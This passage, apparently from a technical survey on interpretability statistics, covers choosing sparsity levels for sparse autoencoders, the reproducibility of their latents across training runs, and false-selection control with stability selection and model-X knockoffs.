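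c_dec = [2 / (p(p − 1))] × Σ |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|, summed over all pairs i < j

If the true features are at right angles and latents i and j contain fractions γᵢ and γⱼ of a shared feature, the cosine between the latents is γᵢγⱼ. When both fractions are 0.3, the cosine is 0.09, but it should be zero. In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens of text, at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. In both, c_dec jumped when L0 fell below an elbow at about 200. They also ran more than 100 *sparse probing* tasks, which measure how well a classifier restricted to a few latents can recognise a labelled concept. Performance peaked at roughly the same L0. This agreement is the main evidence that the measure works on language models as well as toy data, since the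 probing labels are not used to compute c_dec. Most public SAEs they looked up had an L0 below 100, which is too low by this measure.

The exact position of the minimum is less reliable. For Gemma-2-2B at layer 5, the minimum lay somewhere in a wide range above the elbow where c_dec was nearly flat. At layer 12, it was at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using c_dec to rule out clearly wrong L0 values, especially low ones, alongside probing where labels exist. They also built a procedure that lowers L0 during training until c_dec stops falling. It worked well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because c_dec is noisy and responds slowly to changes in L0.

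A single SAE may have no one right L0. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers projected activations onto the latents' directions, expecting mixed latents to give a wide spread around zero. The spread was narrower at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but a separate hump of large projections appeared. They suspect that 750 was too low for some latents, which had become cleaner, and too high for others, which had become more mixed. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which can partly adjust for this and may be why it lost much less probing performance than BatchTopK at high L0. In the toy model, JumpReLU's L0 also stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ.

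The approach assumes that the network's activations are sums of features from a fixed list, so that a true L0 exists. Even then, the best L0 depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, c_dec was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features active at once. An L0 of 200 therefore applies to a dictionary of 32,768 latents at a particular layer, and a smaller dictionary would probably need a lower L0.

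### Choosing by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing L0 and the size of the dictionary together. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the dictionary. For each active latent, the sender must transmit which one it is, at a cost of log₂ p bits, and how strong it is, at a cost of B bits. The message for one token therefore takes at most about

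L0 × (B + log₂ p) bits

For a public GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw activation values at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1, but naming the active entry would take about 1,999 bits and its strength another 7, for a total of 2,006. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, apparently from multiplying the two terms instead of adding them.) The comparison slightly favours the SAE, because the SAE loses 7% of the variance and the other two codes lose none. Still, a low L0 is not enough on its own, because minimising it favours an enormous dictionary of memorised inputs. Description length also includes the extra bits needed to name entries in a larger dictionary.

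To apply the idea, the researcher fixes a tolerance for the reconstruction error, trains SAEs of various sizes and L0 values that meet it, and rounds their activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows. The researcher then adds up the entropy of each latent's rounded activations, which is the average number of bits needed to send them, and keeps the SAE with the lowest total. On images of handwritten digits, this SAE had latents for pen strokes. SAEs with a higher L0 had latents for small fragments, and those with a lower L0 had latents resembling whole digits.

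Minimising description length can also prevent some unnecessary splitting of features. If two features, A and B, are each present on 10% of inputs, an SAE could give each its own latent, or it could use three latents, for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version always has the lower L0, because two of its latents never fire together. Counting only the bits needed to record which latents fire, if A and B are independent, the three-latent version takes 0.954 bits per input and the two-latent version takes 0.938, so the two-latent version has the shorter description. If A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, the three-latent version has the shorter description, at 0.685 bits per input.

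Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can't choose L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because it compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, and these rarely have the same size but different L0. Their toy results suggest a more serious problem: depending on the tolerance, the method can favor the wrong dictionary, as the reconstruction plot does. With a tolerance of 2.73, the mixed dictionary would qualify with five active latents, while the correct one would need more. By the formula above, the mixed dictionary would then have the shorter description.

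### Letting the number vary between inputs

Other designs choose the number of active latents separately for each input. Top-AFA, from *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025), sorts the latents by the size of their contribution and adds them until their combined length is as close as possible to that of the input. It calculates the combined length from the individual lengths, because if the dictionary directions are nearly at right angles, the squared length of a sum of latents is close to the sum of their squared lengths. For an input of length 10 and contributions of length 8, 5, 3 and 3, the running lengths are 8, 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3, so Top-AFA keeps three latents.

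With Top-AFA, the researcher doesn't need to pick L0, but the resulting L0 can be very large. In a comparison in *ClasSAE* (2026), Top-AFA settled at an L0 of about 1,184, while the other standard designs had targets of about 380. Top-AFA explained 99.1% of the variance, while JumpReLU, the best of the other designs, explained 98.6% with about a third of the L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that Top-AFA has an extra loss term whose weight may also influence L0, so the researcher may still partly determine L0 by choosing that weight.

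*AdaptiveK* (2025) uses more latents for more complex text. A linear probe computes a complexity score from the activation, and an S-shaped function converts the score to a value of k between a minimum and a maximum. If the limits are 20 and 320 and the curve has a slope setting of 10, a text in the middle of the complexity range gets 170 latents, and one a fifth of the way up gets 34. A single training run covers the whole range, but the researcher has to choose the two limits and the slope instead of a single k. A low maximum could cause the same mixing as a low L0.

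### Reproducibility across training runs

Another way to judge an SAE is to train it again from a different random seed and see which latents reappear. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on the small model Pythia-70m, using three seeds and a billion tokens for each value of k. They called a latent stable if each of the other two dictionaries contained a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. The share of stable latents was 64.2% at k = 64, 55.7% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256.

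Chance alignment does not explain these matches, since none of the latents in one dictionary passed the 0.7 threshold after Lim and colleagues rotated it at random. At k = 64 and 128, matched latents also fired on much the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

The collapse at k = 256 is partly a failure of training, since 69.3% of the latents never fired. But even among the latents that fired regularly, only about 16% were stable. All the runs used the same text in the same order, which probably makes the dictionaries easier to match, so the shares of stable latents might be lower if the order also varied between runs.

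Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied smaller changes in L0 and several SAE designs. In their main experiment, they trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. They used the same cosine threshold of 0.7, but called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table gives some of their results for dictionaries of 16,384 latents.

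| SAE design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |

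Reproducibility fell steadily as k rose for TopK but barely changed over a similar range for JumpReLU. The L1 design was the most reproducible but explained less variance at a similar L0.

The amount of training text also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. They paired latents one to one and counted a match when the cosine was above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2% of latents matched at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. The share also rose for Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M, reaching 18.2% and 14.9% at 50 million tokens. These figures aren't comparable with those from the seed studies, because the matching rule is stricter and the SAEs being compared were trained on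 different amounts of data.

Reconstruction was again a poor guide. The Gemma-2-2B BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored on average only 0.007 below the reference on a measure of how well the language model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's output, where 1 is perfect. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, as the total amount of data grows, SAEs trained on a fixed fraction of it converge to the same latents as SAEs trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training approaches the best possible solution and that all the best solutions have the same latents, though possibly in a different order.

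### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues give a reason to doubt that there is a single set of latents. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across runs, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents accounted for a second SAE's unstable latents almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did.

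This can happen when many features lie in one plane. Two latents pointing in different directions can span the plane, and another pair would do equally well, so each seed can learn a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues built such a case with 80 ordinary features and 20 features confined to a plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was reproducible. This is a possible cause of unstable latents, but the researchers do not say that it accounts for every unstable latent in a language model.

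Unstable latents also matter less to the network. Removing a set of them from the reconstruction harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. According to automatically generated descriptions, unstable latents more often respond to spelling, such as words starting with "Div", whereas stable latents more often respond to phrases and grammatical constructions. A researcher who studies a single unstable latent may be describing an arbitrary direction within a real region. Reporting the whole region would be more reproducible but harder to interpret.

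### Do the two criteria disagree?

Decoder similarity suggests an L0 near 200 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, while the reproducibility of TopK SAEs in Pythia-70m falls as k rises above 32. These results may not conflict, because the networks differ greatly in size. Activations have 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B and 2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B, so an L0 of 200 is 9% or 10% of the dimension. Pythia-70m has only 512 dimensions, so k = 64 is already 12.5% and k = 256 is 50%. In Gemma-2-2B, 50% would be an L0 of about 1,150, far above the value where decoder similarity is lowest. If the best L0 grows with the dimension, k = 256 is too high for Pythia-70m by both criteria. Nobody has established that it does, so this conversion is only a rough guide.

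GPT-2 provides better evidence of a real disagreement. As k rose from 32 to 80, or from 4% to 10% of the model's 768 dimensions, the stable share of TopK latents fell from 62% to 50%. A researcher aiming for 10% would therefore lose some reproducibility. With JumpReLU, the loss was only about two percentage points, so the conflict depends on the autoencoder's design.

Dictionary size and training length also affect the share of latents that are stable. At layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share fell from 68% to 51% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. At layer 4 of Pythia-160M it rose from 42% to 63%, while at layer 7 of the same model the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%. Longer training generally improved stability. Among latents in Pythia-70m that fired regularly and were clearly stable or unstable, Lim and colleagues found that,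 at k = 64, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. In GPT-2, however, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. A comparison of two values of k therefore needs the same network, layer, dictionary size and amount of text, and even then the larger k might reach the same stability with more training.

None of these studies measured both criteria on the same SAEs across a wide range of L0. Lim and colleagues mention that as k rose, reproducibility fell but latents within a dictionary became less alike, which by itself would favour a larger k. However, most latents at k = 256 were dead. If dead latents stay near their random starting directions, they lower the average similarity even if the live latents are no less alike.

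Another of their results is harder to reconcile with treating similarity as a sign of mixing. They tried to predict from a single run which latents would be stable, and the best single predictor was a latent's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A randomly chosen stable latent had closer neighbours than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time. Decoder similarity averages over all pairs, so it can fall while some groups of latents stay close together. Still, a researcher who discarded latents for having near neighbours would tend to discard the stable ones.

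Both measures help to spot a badly trained SAE, but neither limits the number of false selections. Decoder similarity is an average over about 537 million pairs for 32,768 latents, so it can't identify which latents are wrong. Reappearance gives a figure for each latent, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share collapsed when they trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2. But reappearing in 95% of runs doesn't mean that a latent has a 5% chance of being false. In the five-feature model, an L0 of 1.8 pushed training towards a particular mixture, so new seeds would probably reproduce the same wrong latents. A latent for French text that reappears in every run is also null for any behaviour unrelated to French. Stability selection turns reappearance into a limit on E[V] by counting how often a unit is selected for a specific outcome across subsamples of the data, and by restricting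 how many units each subsample may select.

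## Keeping the units chosen in most subsamples, or stability selection

A selector run on different data returns a somewhat different list of units. A unit with a real link to the outcome should appear on most of these lists, while a null unit selected by chance should appear on few. Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced, uses this difference to limit E[V], the expected number of null units selected. It needs no p-values and works with many selectors, such as a lasso probe or a ranking that keeps the 20 highest-scoring latents.

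### The procedure

1. Draw a random half of the prompts, without replacement.
2. Run the selector on that half and record which units it picks.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. For each unit, compute the selection frequency, which is the share of half-samples on which the selector picked it.
5. Keep every unit whose frequency is at least π, typically between 0.6 and 0.9.

In the full version, the selector runs at several values of λ on each half-sample, and each unit is scored by its highest selection frequency across those values. When a lasso has more units than prompts, fitting it to 100 half-samples takes about 25 times as long as fitting it once to all the data, or about three times as long as ten-fold cross-validation. The researcher can store the activations or attribution scores for each prompt and reuse them, so the network doesn't have to run again.

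Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried stability selection on the partly shuffled vitamin data, where the cross-validated lasso had kept 14 shuffled genes. The first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled.

### Why a high frequency is hard to reach by luck

Let s be the average number of units that the selector picks on a half-sample. The proof assumes that the null units are *exchangeable*, meaning that relabelling them would not change the joint distribution of which ones the selector picks, so they all have the same probability of selection. It also assumes that the selector is no worse than random guessing, so that it picks at least as large a share of the relevant units as of the null ones. Under these assumptions, the selector picks each null unit with probability at most s/p, the average selection probability over all p units.

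Suppose we split the prompts at random into two halves. The halves share no prompts, so the selections on them are independent, and the selector picks a given null unit on both with probability at most (s/p)².

If a unit is selected in a fraction f of all possible half-samples, it is selected on both halves in at least 2f − 1 of the splits. This is because the selector misses the unit on each half in a fraction 1 − f of the splits, so it misses it on at least one half in at most 2(1 − f) of them. For example, a unit with a selection frequency of 0.9 is selected on both halves in at least 80% of splits.

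Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches a level c with probability at most m/c. For a null unit, the share of splits with a double selection has a mean of at most (s/p)², and it must reach 2π − 1 before the unit can enter the list. The probability of this is at most (s/p)²/(2π − 1). There are at most p null units, so

E[V] ≤ s² / ((2π − 1)p)

### Choosing s

At π = 0.9 the limit is 1.25 × s²/p, so a researcher who wants at most one false selection on average should set s to √(0.8p). With a ranking, the researcher can take the top s units, and with a lasso, they can stop once s units have entered.

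The choice of s also limits the length of the final list. With a single setting of the selector, the frequencies of all units add up to s, so at most s/π units can have a frequency of π or more.

| Candidate units | s | Limit on E[V] at π = 0.9 | Longest possible list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 attention heads | 10 | 0.87 | 11 |
| 144 attention heads | 20 | 3.5 | 22 |
| 512 latents | 20 | 0.98 | 22 |
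| 32,768 latents | 20 | 0.015 | 22 |
| 32,768 latents | 160 | 0.98 | 177 |

The method suits large dictionaries better than small sets of heads. If 20 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads matter for a task, the method can find at most 11 of them with s = 10. Raising s to 20 lets it find more, but also raises the limit on false selections to 3.5.

A limit on E[V] applies to the average number of false selections, whereas the FDR also depends on the list's length. With 512 latents and s = 20, the limit is 0.98 whether the list has 20 latents or two. Dividing 0.98 by the list's length doesn't give a limit on the FDR. If every latent is null, any non-empty list is entirely false, even though the average number of false selections can be below 0.98.

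The FDR never exceeds E[V], so a strict limit on E[V] also controls the FDR. To guarantee an FDR of at most 0.1 this way with π = 0.9, s² must be at most 0.08p. The largest allowed s is then 6 for 512 latents and 51 for 32,768, and the final lists contain at most 6 and 56 latents, respectively.

### Can latents be exchangeable?

Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than one would wish. It holds, for example, if the null activations are jointly normal with the same variance and the same correlation between every pair. SAE latents do not meet these conditions, and even their firing rates differ. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that reappeared across training runs fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that did not. On a half-sample of 500 independent tokens, a latent with the lower rate has a 41% chance of never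 firing, compared with 11% for one with the higher rate. A half-sample in which a latent never fires provides no evidence for selecting it, so the two latents have different chances of selection.

A low firing rate does not in itself invalidate the bound. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, note that exchangeability can be replaced by the weaker condition that no null unit has a selection probability above s/p, which is 3.9% for 512 latents and s = 20. The bound can fail when the selector favours some null units, perhaps because they fire often or are correlated with relevant ones. If it picks the same ten null latents and ten relevant ones on every half-sample, all ten null latents will enter the list, although the formula gives a limit of 0.98 expected false selections.

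*2D Stability Selection* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2026) simulates a milder case with 1,000 variables and 100 observations. Five variables were relevant, and ten irrelevant ones were correlated with them. On average, the lasso selected each of these ten in 47% of half-samples, compared with 56% for each of the four weaker relevant variables. More data may not help, because the lasso can keep selecting such an irrelevant variable at any sample size. Adding moderate random noise to the variables before each fit reduced the selection rate of the ten to 9%, but much stronger noise also removed the relevant variables. On average, the noise acts like a *ridge penalty*, a penalty on the squared coefficients. In these simulations, an elastic net, which combines this penalty with the lasso's, excluded the ten just as well without any noise. The paper also shows that adding noise can make selection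 worse in other designs.

A selector based on association can also favour latents whose ablation has no effect, and the bound does not cover these. A researcher who wants to limit such false selections needs a selector that ranks latents by their ablation effects.

The bound has often held for the plain lasso even where exchangeability probably fails. Meinshausen and Bühlmann took the variables from two real genetic datasets and generated outcomes from up to 12 of them, so they knew which variables were relevant. They used π = 0.6 and s = √(0.8p), for which the formula gives a limit of 4 false selections, although they state it as 2.5. They report that the number stayed well controlled at the lower figure.

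Philipp, Lee and Xing (2017), in *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection*, ran a larger test. With the limit set at 1, the lasso made 0.20 false selections on average over 5,600 datasets, and 1.04 on its worst type of data, a simulated human genome. Methods that select variables in groups made more false selections. The group lasso averaged 1.27, and a method with overlapping groups averaged 4.95 and reached 12.95 on the simulated genome. If a group contains both relevant and null variables, these methods can select the null ones along with the relevant ones on every half-sample. The same could happen when a researcher selects groups of weights in a network.

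### Complementary pairs

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by changing what the bound counts. Their version draws the half-samples in pairs that share no observations and computes each unit's frequency over all the halves. Call a unit *rarely chosen* if the selector picks it on a half-sample with probability at most θ. Then

E[rarely chosen units kept] ≤ θ/(2π − 1) × E[rarely chosen units picked on one half-sample]

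The proof uses the same steps as before, but applies them to each unit's own selection probability. It requires independent prompts and works for any number of pairs, even one. Shah and Samworth suggest θ = s/p, which makes the right-hand side at most s²/((2π − 1)p), as in the original formula.

The figures in the table therefore still apply, but to rarely chosen units instead of null ones. The two groups can differ, since a relevant latent with a weak effect may be rarely chosen and a null latent may be chosen often. As *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out, the new bound does not control E[V]. It does not cover the ten null latents that the selector picks on every half-sample.

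A researcher can bound E[V], the expected number of null latents kept, with a weaker assumption than exchangeability. If no null latent has a selection probability above 10%, then E[V] is at most 0.1 × s/(2π − 1), or 2.5 at s = 20 and π = 0.9. A researcher can't confirm this assumption from the data, because nobody knows which latents are null, but it is specific enough for others to dispute.

Shah and Samworth also tightened the bound using the share of pairs in which both halves pick a given unit. If the distribution of this share has a single peak for every rarely chosen unit, the factor 1/(2π − 1) falls from 1.25 to about 0.43 at π = 0.9 with 50 pairs. With s = 20, the bound drops from 0.98 to 0.34 for 512 latents and from 3.5 to 1.2 for 144 heads.

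A stronger assumption about the shape of the distribution gives an even tighter bound, which must be computed numerically and also allows values of π below 0.5. On a colon cancer dataset with 1,908 genes, s = 8 and a limit of 0.5, the original formula kept 1.1 genes on average and this bound kept 5.1. In the simulations, the largest violation of this bound was an average of 1.034 against a limit of 1. Shah and Samworth recommend this bound as the default, with 50 pairs.

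### Interchangeable latents split the vote

Stability selection can also miss the most important signal in the data. The activations of the two French latents discussed earlier, A and B, have a correlation of 0.99. The lasso selects only one of them on each half-sample, and small differences between the half-samples determine which. Each is therefore selected about 50% of the time, and a threshold of π = 0.9 excludes both.

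Faletto and Bien studied two noisy copies of a strong variable alongside a weaker independent one. They proved that as the data grow and the copies become more alike, the selection frequency of each copy tends to at most one half, while that of the weaker variable tends to 1. With more copies, each is selected less often. In a simulation with ten copies, ten weak variables and 80 irrelevant ones, the copies were selected less often than many of the weak variables, although any one copy would have predicted the outcome better.

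Language models meet the conditions for this. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examined 22 neurons that an L1-penalised probe had selected in Gemma 3 4B as signs of made-up answers. Of these, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with other candidate neurons. Refitting the probe on resampled data gave sets of neurons with an average *Jaccard index* (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) of only 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the dataset.

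The most direct remedy is to group the units. Faletto and Bien sort them into clusters and count the half-samples on which the selector picks at least one member of each cluster. The French cluster then gets a frequency of 100%. The bounds still hold, with p as the number of clusters and s as the average number of clusters picked. But merging 512 latents into 200 clusters raises the limit at s = 20 from 0.98 to 2.5, and large null clusters have more chances to be selected than small ones. The result also doesn't show which member of a selected cluster matters.

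An elastic net is another option. Its ridge penalty favours spreading a coefficient over similar units, so the selector tends to pick A and B together. Both can then pass, but each counts towards s, which raises the limit.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed the *randomised lasso*, which divides each unit's penalty by a random weight between α and 1 on every fit. It is good at removing null units that are correlated with relevant ones. On the vitamin data with α = 0.2, all six unshuffled genes ranked ahead of every shuffled one. But it should do little for near-copies, because the lasso will tend to select whichever copy has the smaller penalty, which changes at random between fits. The method's theory also excludes exact copies.

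Lowering π is the least useful remedy. Keeping two copies with frequencies just above 50% would need a π of about 0.51, where the original bound for 512 latents and s = 20 is 39 false selections. Reducing the bound to 1 would require selecting only three latents per half-sample. Keeping ten copies with frequencies near 10% would need a far lower π, but the original bound holds only for π above 0.5.

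### Measuring the stability of the whole list

Selection frequencies describe single units. Nouraie and Muller (2024), in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, add a score for the selector as a whole, taken from earlier work by Nogueira and colleagues:

Φ = 1 − [average of vⱼ over all units] / [(s/p)(1 − s/p)]

Here vⱼ is the variance of unit j's selections across the half-samples, where a selection is 1 if the selector picked the unit and 0 if it didn't. Φ is 1 if every half-sample gives the same list and about 0 if the selector picks at random. By convention, values above 0.75 are excellent and values below 0.4 are poor.

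Nouraie and Muller use the smallest λ for which Φ reaches 0.75, then apply the usual bound to choose π. If Φ never reaches 0.75, they use the smallest λ whose Φ is within one standard deviation of the highest Φ. They also plot Φ against the number of half-samples and stop when Φ levels off. In their simulated data, the λ with the lowest cross-validation error had poor stability.

Selectors with nearly the same Φ can lead to very different lists. Suppose a selector picks 20 of 512 latents each time. If ten of them are always the same and the other ten are random, Φ is 0.49. If the selector instead chooses at random between two copies of each of 20 latents, Φ is 0.48. At π = 0.9, stability selection keeps ten latents in the first case and none in the second. A high Φ also doesn't rule out false selections, since a selector that always picks the same null units has a Φ of 1.

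### What resampling the prompts leaves untested

A latent's selection frequency estimates the chance that the selector would pick it with half as many prompts, not the chance that it would pick it again in a new study of the same size. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) found in simulations that the lasso's selection frequencies on resampled data differed from its actual selection probabilities.

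All half-samples also use the same network, layer and SAE. A latent that mixes two features therefore does so in every half-sample, and it can still be selected in 100% of them. The same is true of a latent that would not reappear in an SAE trained from another seed. Repeating the selection with several SAEs would test this, but the researcher would first have to match latents between the SAEs, and the bound does not cover variation between SAEs.

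Stability selection can mislead when prompts share templates. In the capital-city data described earlier, 1,020 prompts came from 20 templates. Any random half almost certainly contains all 20, so a latent that responds to the wording of one template can look stable on every half-sample. The proof also requires the two halves of a split to be independent, but shared templates make them dependent. Drawing ten whole templates for each half would better test whether a latent's link to the outcome carries over to new wording.

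### Recent use on network internals

Few studies apply stability selection to the inside of a network, and even fewer use its bound. Some of the 2026 work on the method concerns other kinds of data. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) selects properties of DNA and RNA sequences, such as how often the letters C and G occur together, and *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) selects columns in scientific data tables. Barnard's software counts a column as selected if its importance is above the median, so s is about half of p. Barnard does not claim a limit on false selections, and the formula would not give a useful one, because with the default π of 0.7 it would allow false selections equal to 62.5% of all candidates.

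Other studies resample the data to measure how much lists of neurons overlap. *RACE* (2026) ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B using between 10 and 300 coding problems and compared each list with the one from all 378. For the top 1% of MLP neurons, the Jaccard index rose from 0.58 with 10 problems to 0.92 with 300. Some of this rise is automatic, because the 300 problems are 79% of the full set. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which looks for neurons specific to one language, drops a neuron if the sign of its effect is too unstable across resamples, then replaces it with the next-best candidate. The list therefore always has the same length, even if no neuron is relevant. (Certified circuits, which also count votes over subsamples, come with a guarantee about stability instead of one about false selections.)

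In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) come closer to stability selection. They recorded the activations of 9,216 units in the language model BERT and used an L1-penalised probe to find those that distinguish human from AI-written text. They fitted the probe 15 times, on five cross-validation folds with each of three random seeds, and kept the units it picked at least 12 times. For text by GPT-4, the probe picked 74 units per fit on average, and 60 units met the 12-fit threshold. If the fits had used independent half-samples with the same average, the formula would have limited the expected number of false selections to 0.99. But the bound doesn't apply, because each fit used 80% of the texts and any two fits with the same seed shared three quarters of their texts. Training sets this similar are also likely to give higher selection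 frequencies than half-samples would.

When Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the activations of the units picked in each fit with their averages, a probe that read all 9,216 values lost little accuracy. Many units besides the stable ones evidently carry much the same information, which is what we would expect if the selection had missed many near-copies.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) uses the bound on neurons in a language model. It fits an elastic net on 20 resamples, each half the size of the data, and keeps neurons selected in more than 60% of them. It describes the expected number of false selections as well below one. At a threshold of π = 0.6, this requires s² to be well below 0.2p, where s is the number of neurons selected per resample and p is the number of candidates. With 100,000 candidates, the elastic net would have to select far fewer than 141 neurons per resample. Twenty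 resamples also give only a rough estimate of each neuron's selection frequency. A neuron whose true frequency is 50% has a 13% chance of passing the 60% threshold by luck, compared with about 2% with 100 resamples.

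## Comparing each latent with a synthetic copy, the knockoff method

The bound from stability selection depends on how often the selector picks null latents, which nobody can observe. The knockoff method estimates this from the data. The researcher makes a synthetic copy of every latent, called a *knockoff*, which has no link of its own to the outcome, and fits one model to the originals and copies together. If many copies get larger coefficients than their originals, many null originals probably have large coefficients too. The researcher uses the number of such copies to limit the FDR, without needing p-values.

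*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced model-X knockoffs. This version assumes that the researcher knows the joint distribution of the activations, but the outcome may depend on them in any way. It tests the conditional null, so a latent counts as relevant only if it adds information about the outcome beyond what the other latents provide.

### Making the copies

The copies have to satisfy a *swap condition*: exchanging any set of latents with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all 2p variables unchanged. With three latents, for example, these two lists must have the same distribution:

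(X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃)

(X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃)

The researcher must also generate the copies without looking at the outcome.

Copies made by shuffling each latent's activations across prompts would not work. Suppose latent A is relevant and latent B is null but correlated with A. B is then correlated with the outcome, while its shuffled copy is not, so B would look relevant. The swap condition prevents this because it requires B's copy to have the same relationship with A as B has.

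If the activations are normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the researcher can draw the copies as

X̃ = (I − DΣ⁻¹)X + noise

where the noise is normal with covariance 2D − DΣ⁻¹D, and D is a diagonal matrix with entries d₁, …, dₚ. The copies then have the same covariances with each other as the originals. The copy of latent j also has the same covariance as its original with every other latent, and its covariance with the original itself is lower than the original's variance by dⱼ. A larger dⱼ makes the copy less like the original, so a real effect is easier to detect. But the formula works only if D is small enough for the noise to have a valid covariance matrix.

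The simplest choice is to use the same d for every latent. If the latents are scaled to have variance 1, d is the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. For the two French latents with a correlation of 0.99, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.01, so d is 0.02 and each copy has a correlation of 0.98 with its original. Adding more latents can't raise the smallest eigenvalue, so a single pair like this gives every copy in the dictionary a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original. If a latent has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, it would then take about 600 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting that the latent adds something to its own copy, whereas an ordinary marginal test needs about 29.

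Candès and colleagues also describe a construction that chooses each dⱼ separately, so that power drops mainly for latents that are near-copies of others. This construction is too slow for large p, so they solve an approximate version in blocks. Low power is a practical concern for SAEs, because Gaussian knockoffs selected nothing in a comparison described in the next section.

### From coefficients to a list

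The researcher fits a lasso to the outcome using all 2p columns and computes, for each latent,

Wⱼ = |bⱼ| − |b̃ⱼ|

where bⱼ is the coefficient of the original and b̃ⱼ that of its copy. Other measures of importance also work, provided that exchanging a latent with its copy reverses the sign of Wⱼ. The researcher can even choose λ by cross-validation, since this treats originals and copies alike.

If a latent is null, swapping it with its copy gives an equally probable dataset, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. Candès and colleagues proved the stronger result that, given the absolute values of all the W's, the signs of the null ones are independent fair coin flips. So the number of null latents with W at or below −t is a good estimate of the number with W at or above t. The researcher doesn't know which latents are null, but can count all those with W at or below −t. Any relevant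 latents among them can only raise the estimate.

The knockoff+ rule finds the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and keeps every latent with W ≥ t. Take 14 latents with W values of 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, −0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.45, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, and let q be 0.2.

| Threshold t | Latents with W ≥ t | Latents with W ≤ −t | Ratio |
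|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 3 | 0.36 |

The smallest threshold with a ratio of at most 0.2 is 0.45, so the rule keeps ten latents. The ratio is above 0.2 at some larger thresholds, but this doesn't affect the choice.

To see why this limits the FDR, let N₊ be the number of null latents with W ≥ t, N₋ the number with W ≤ −t, and R the length of the list. The false share of the list is

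N₊/R = [N₊/(1 + N₋)] × [(1 + N₋)/R]

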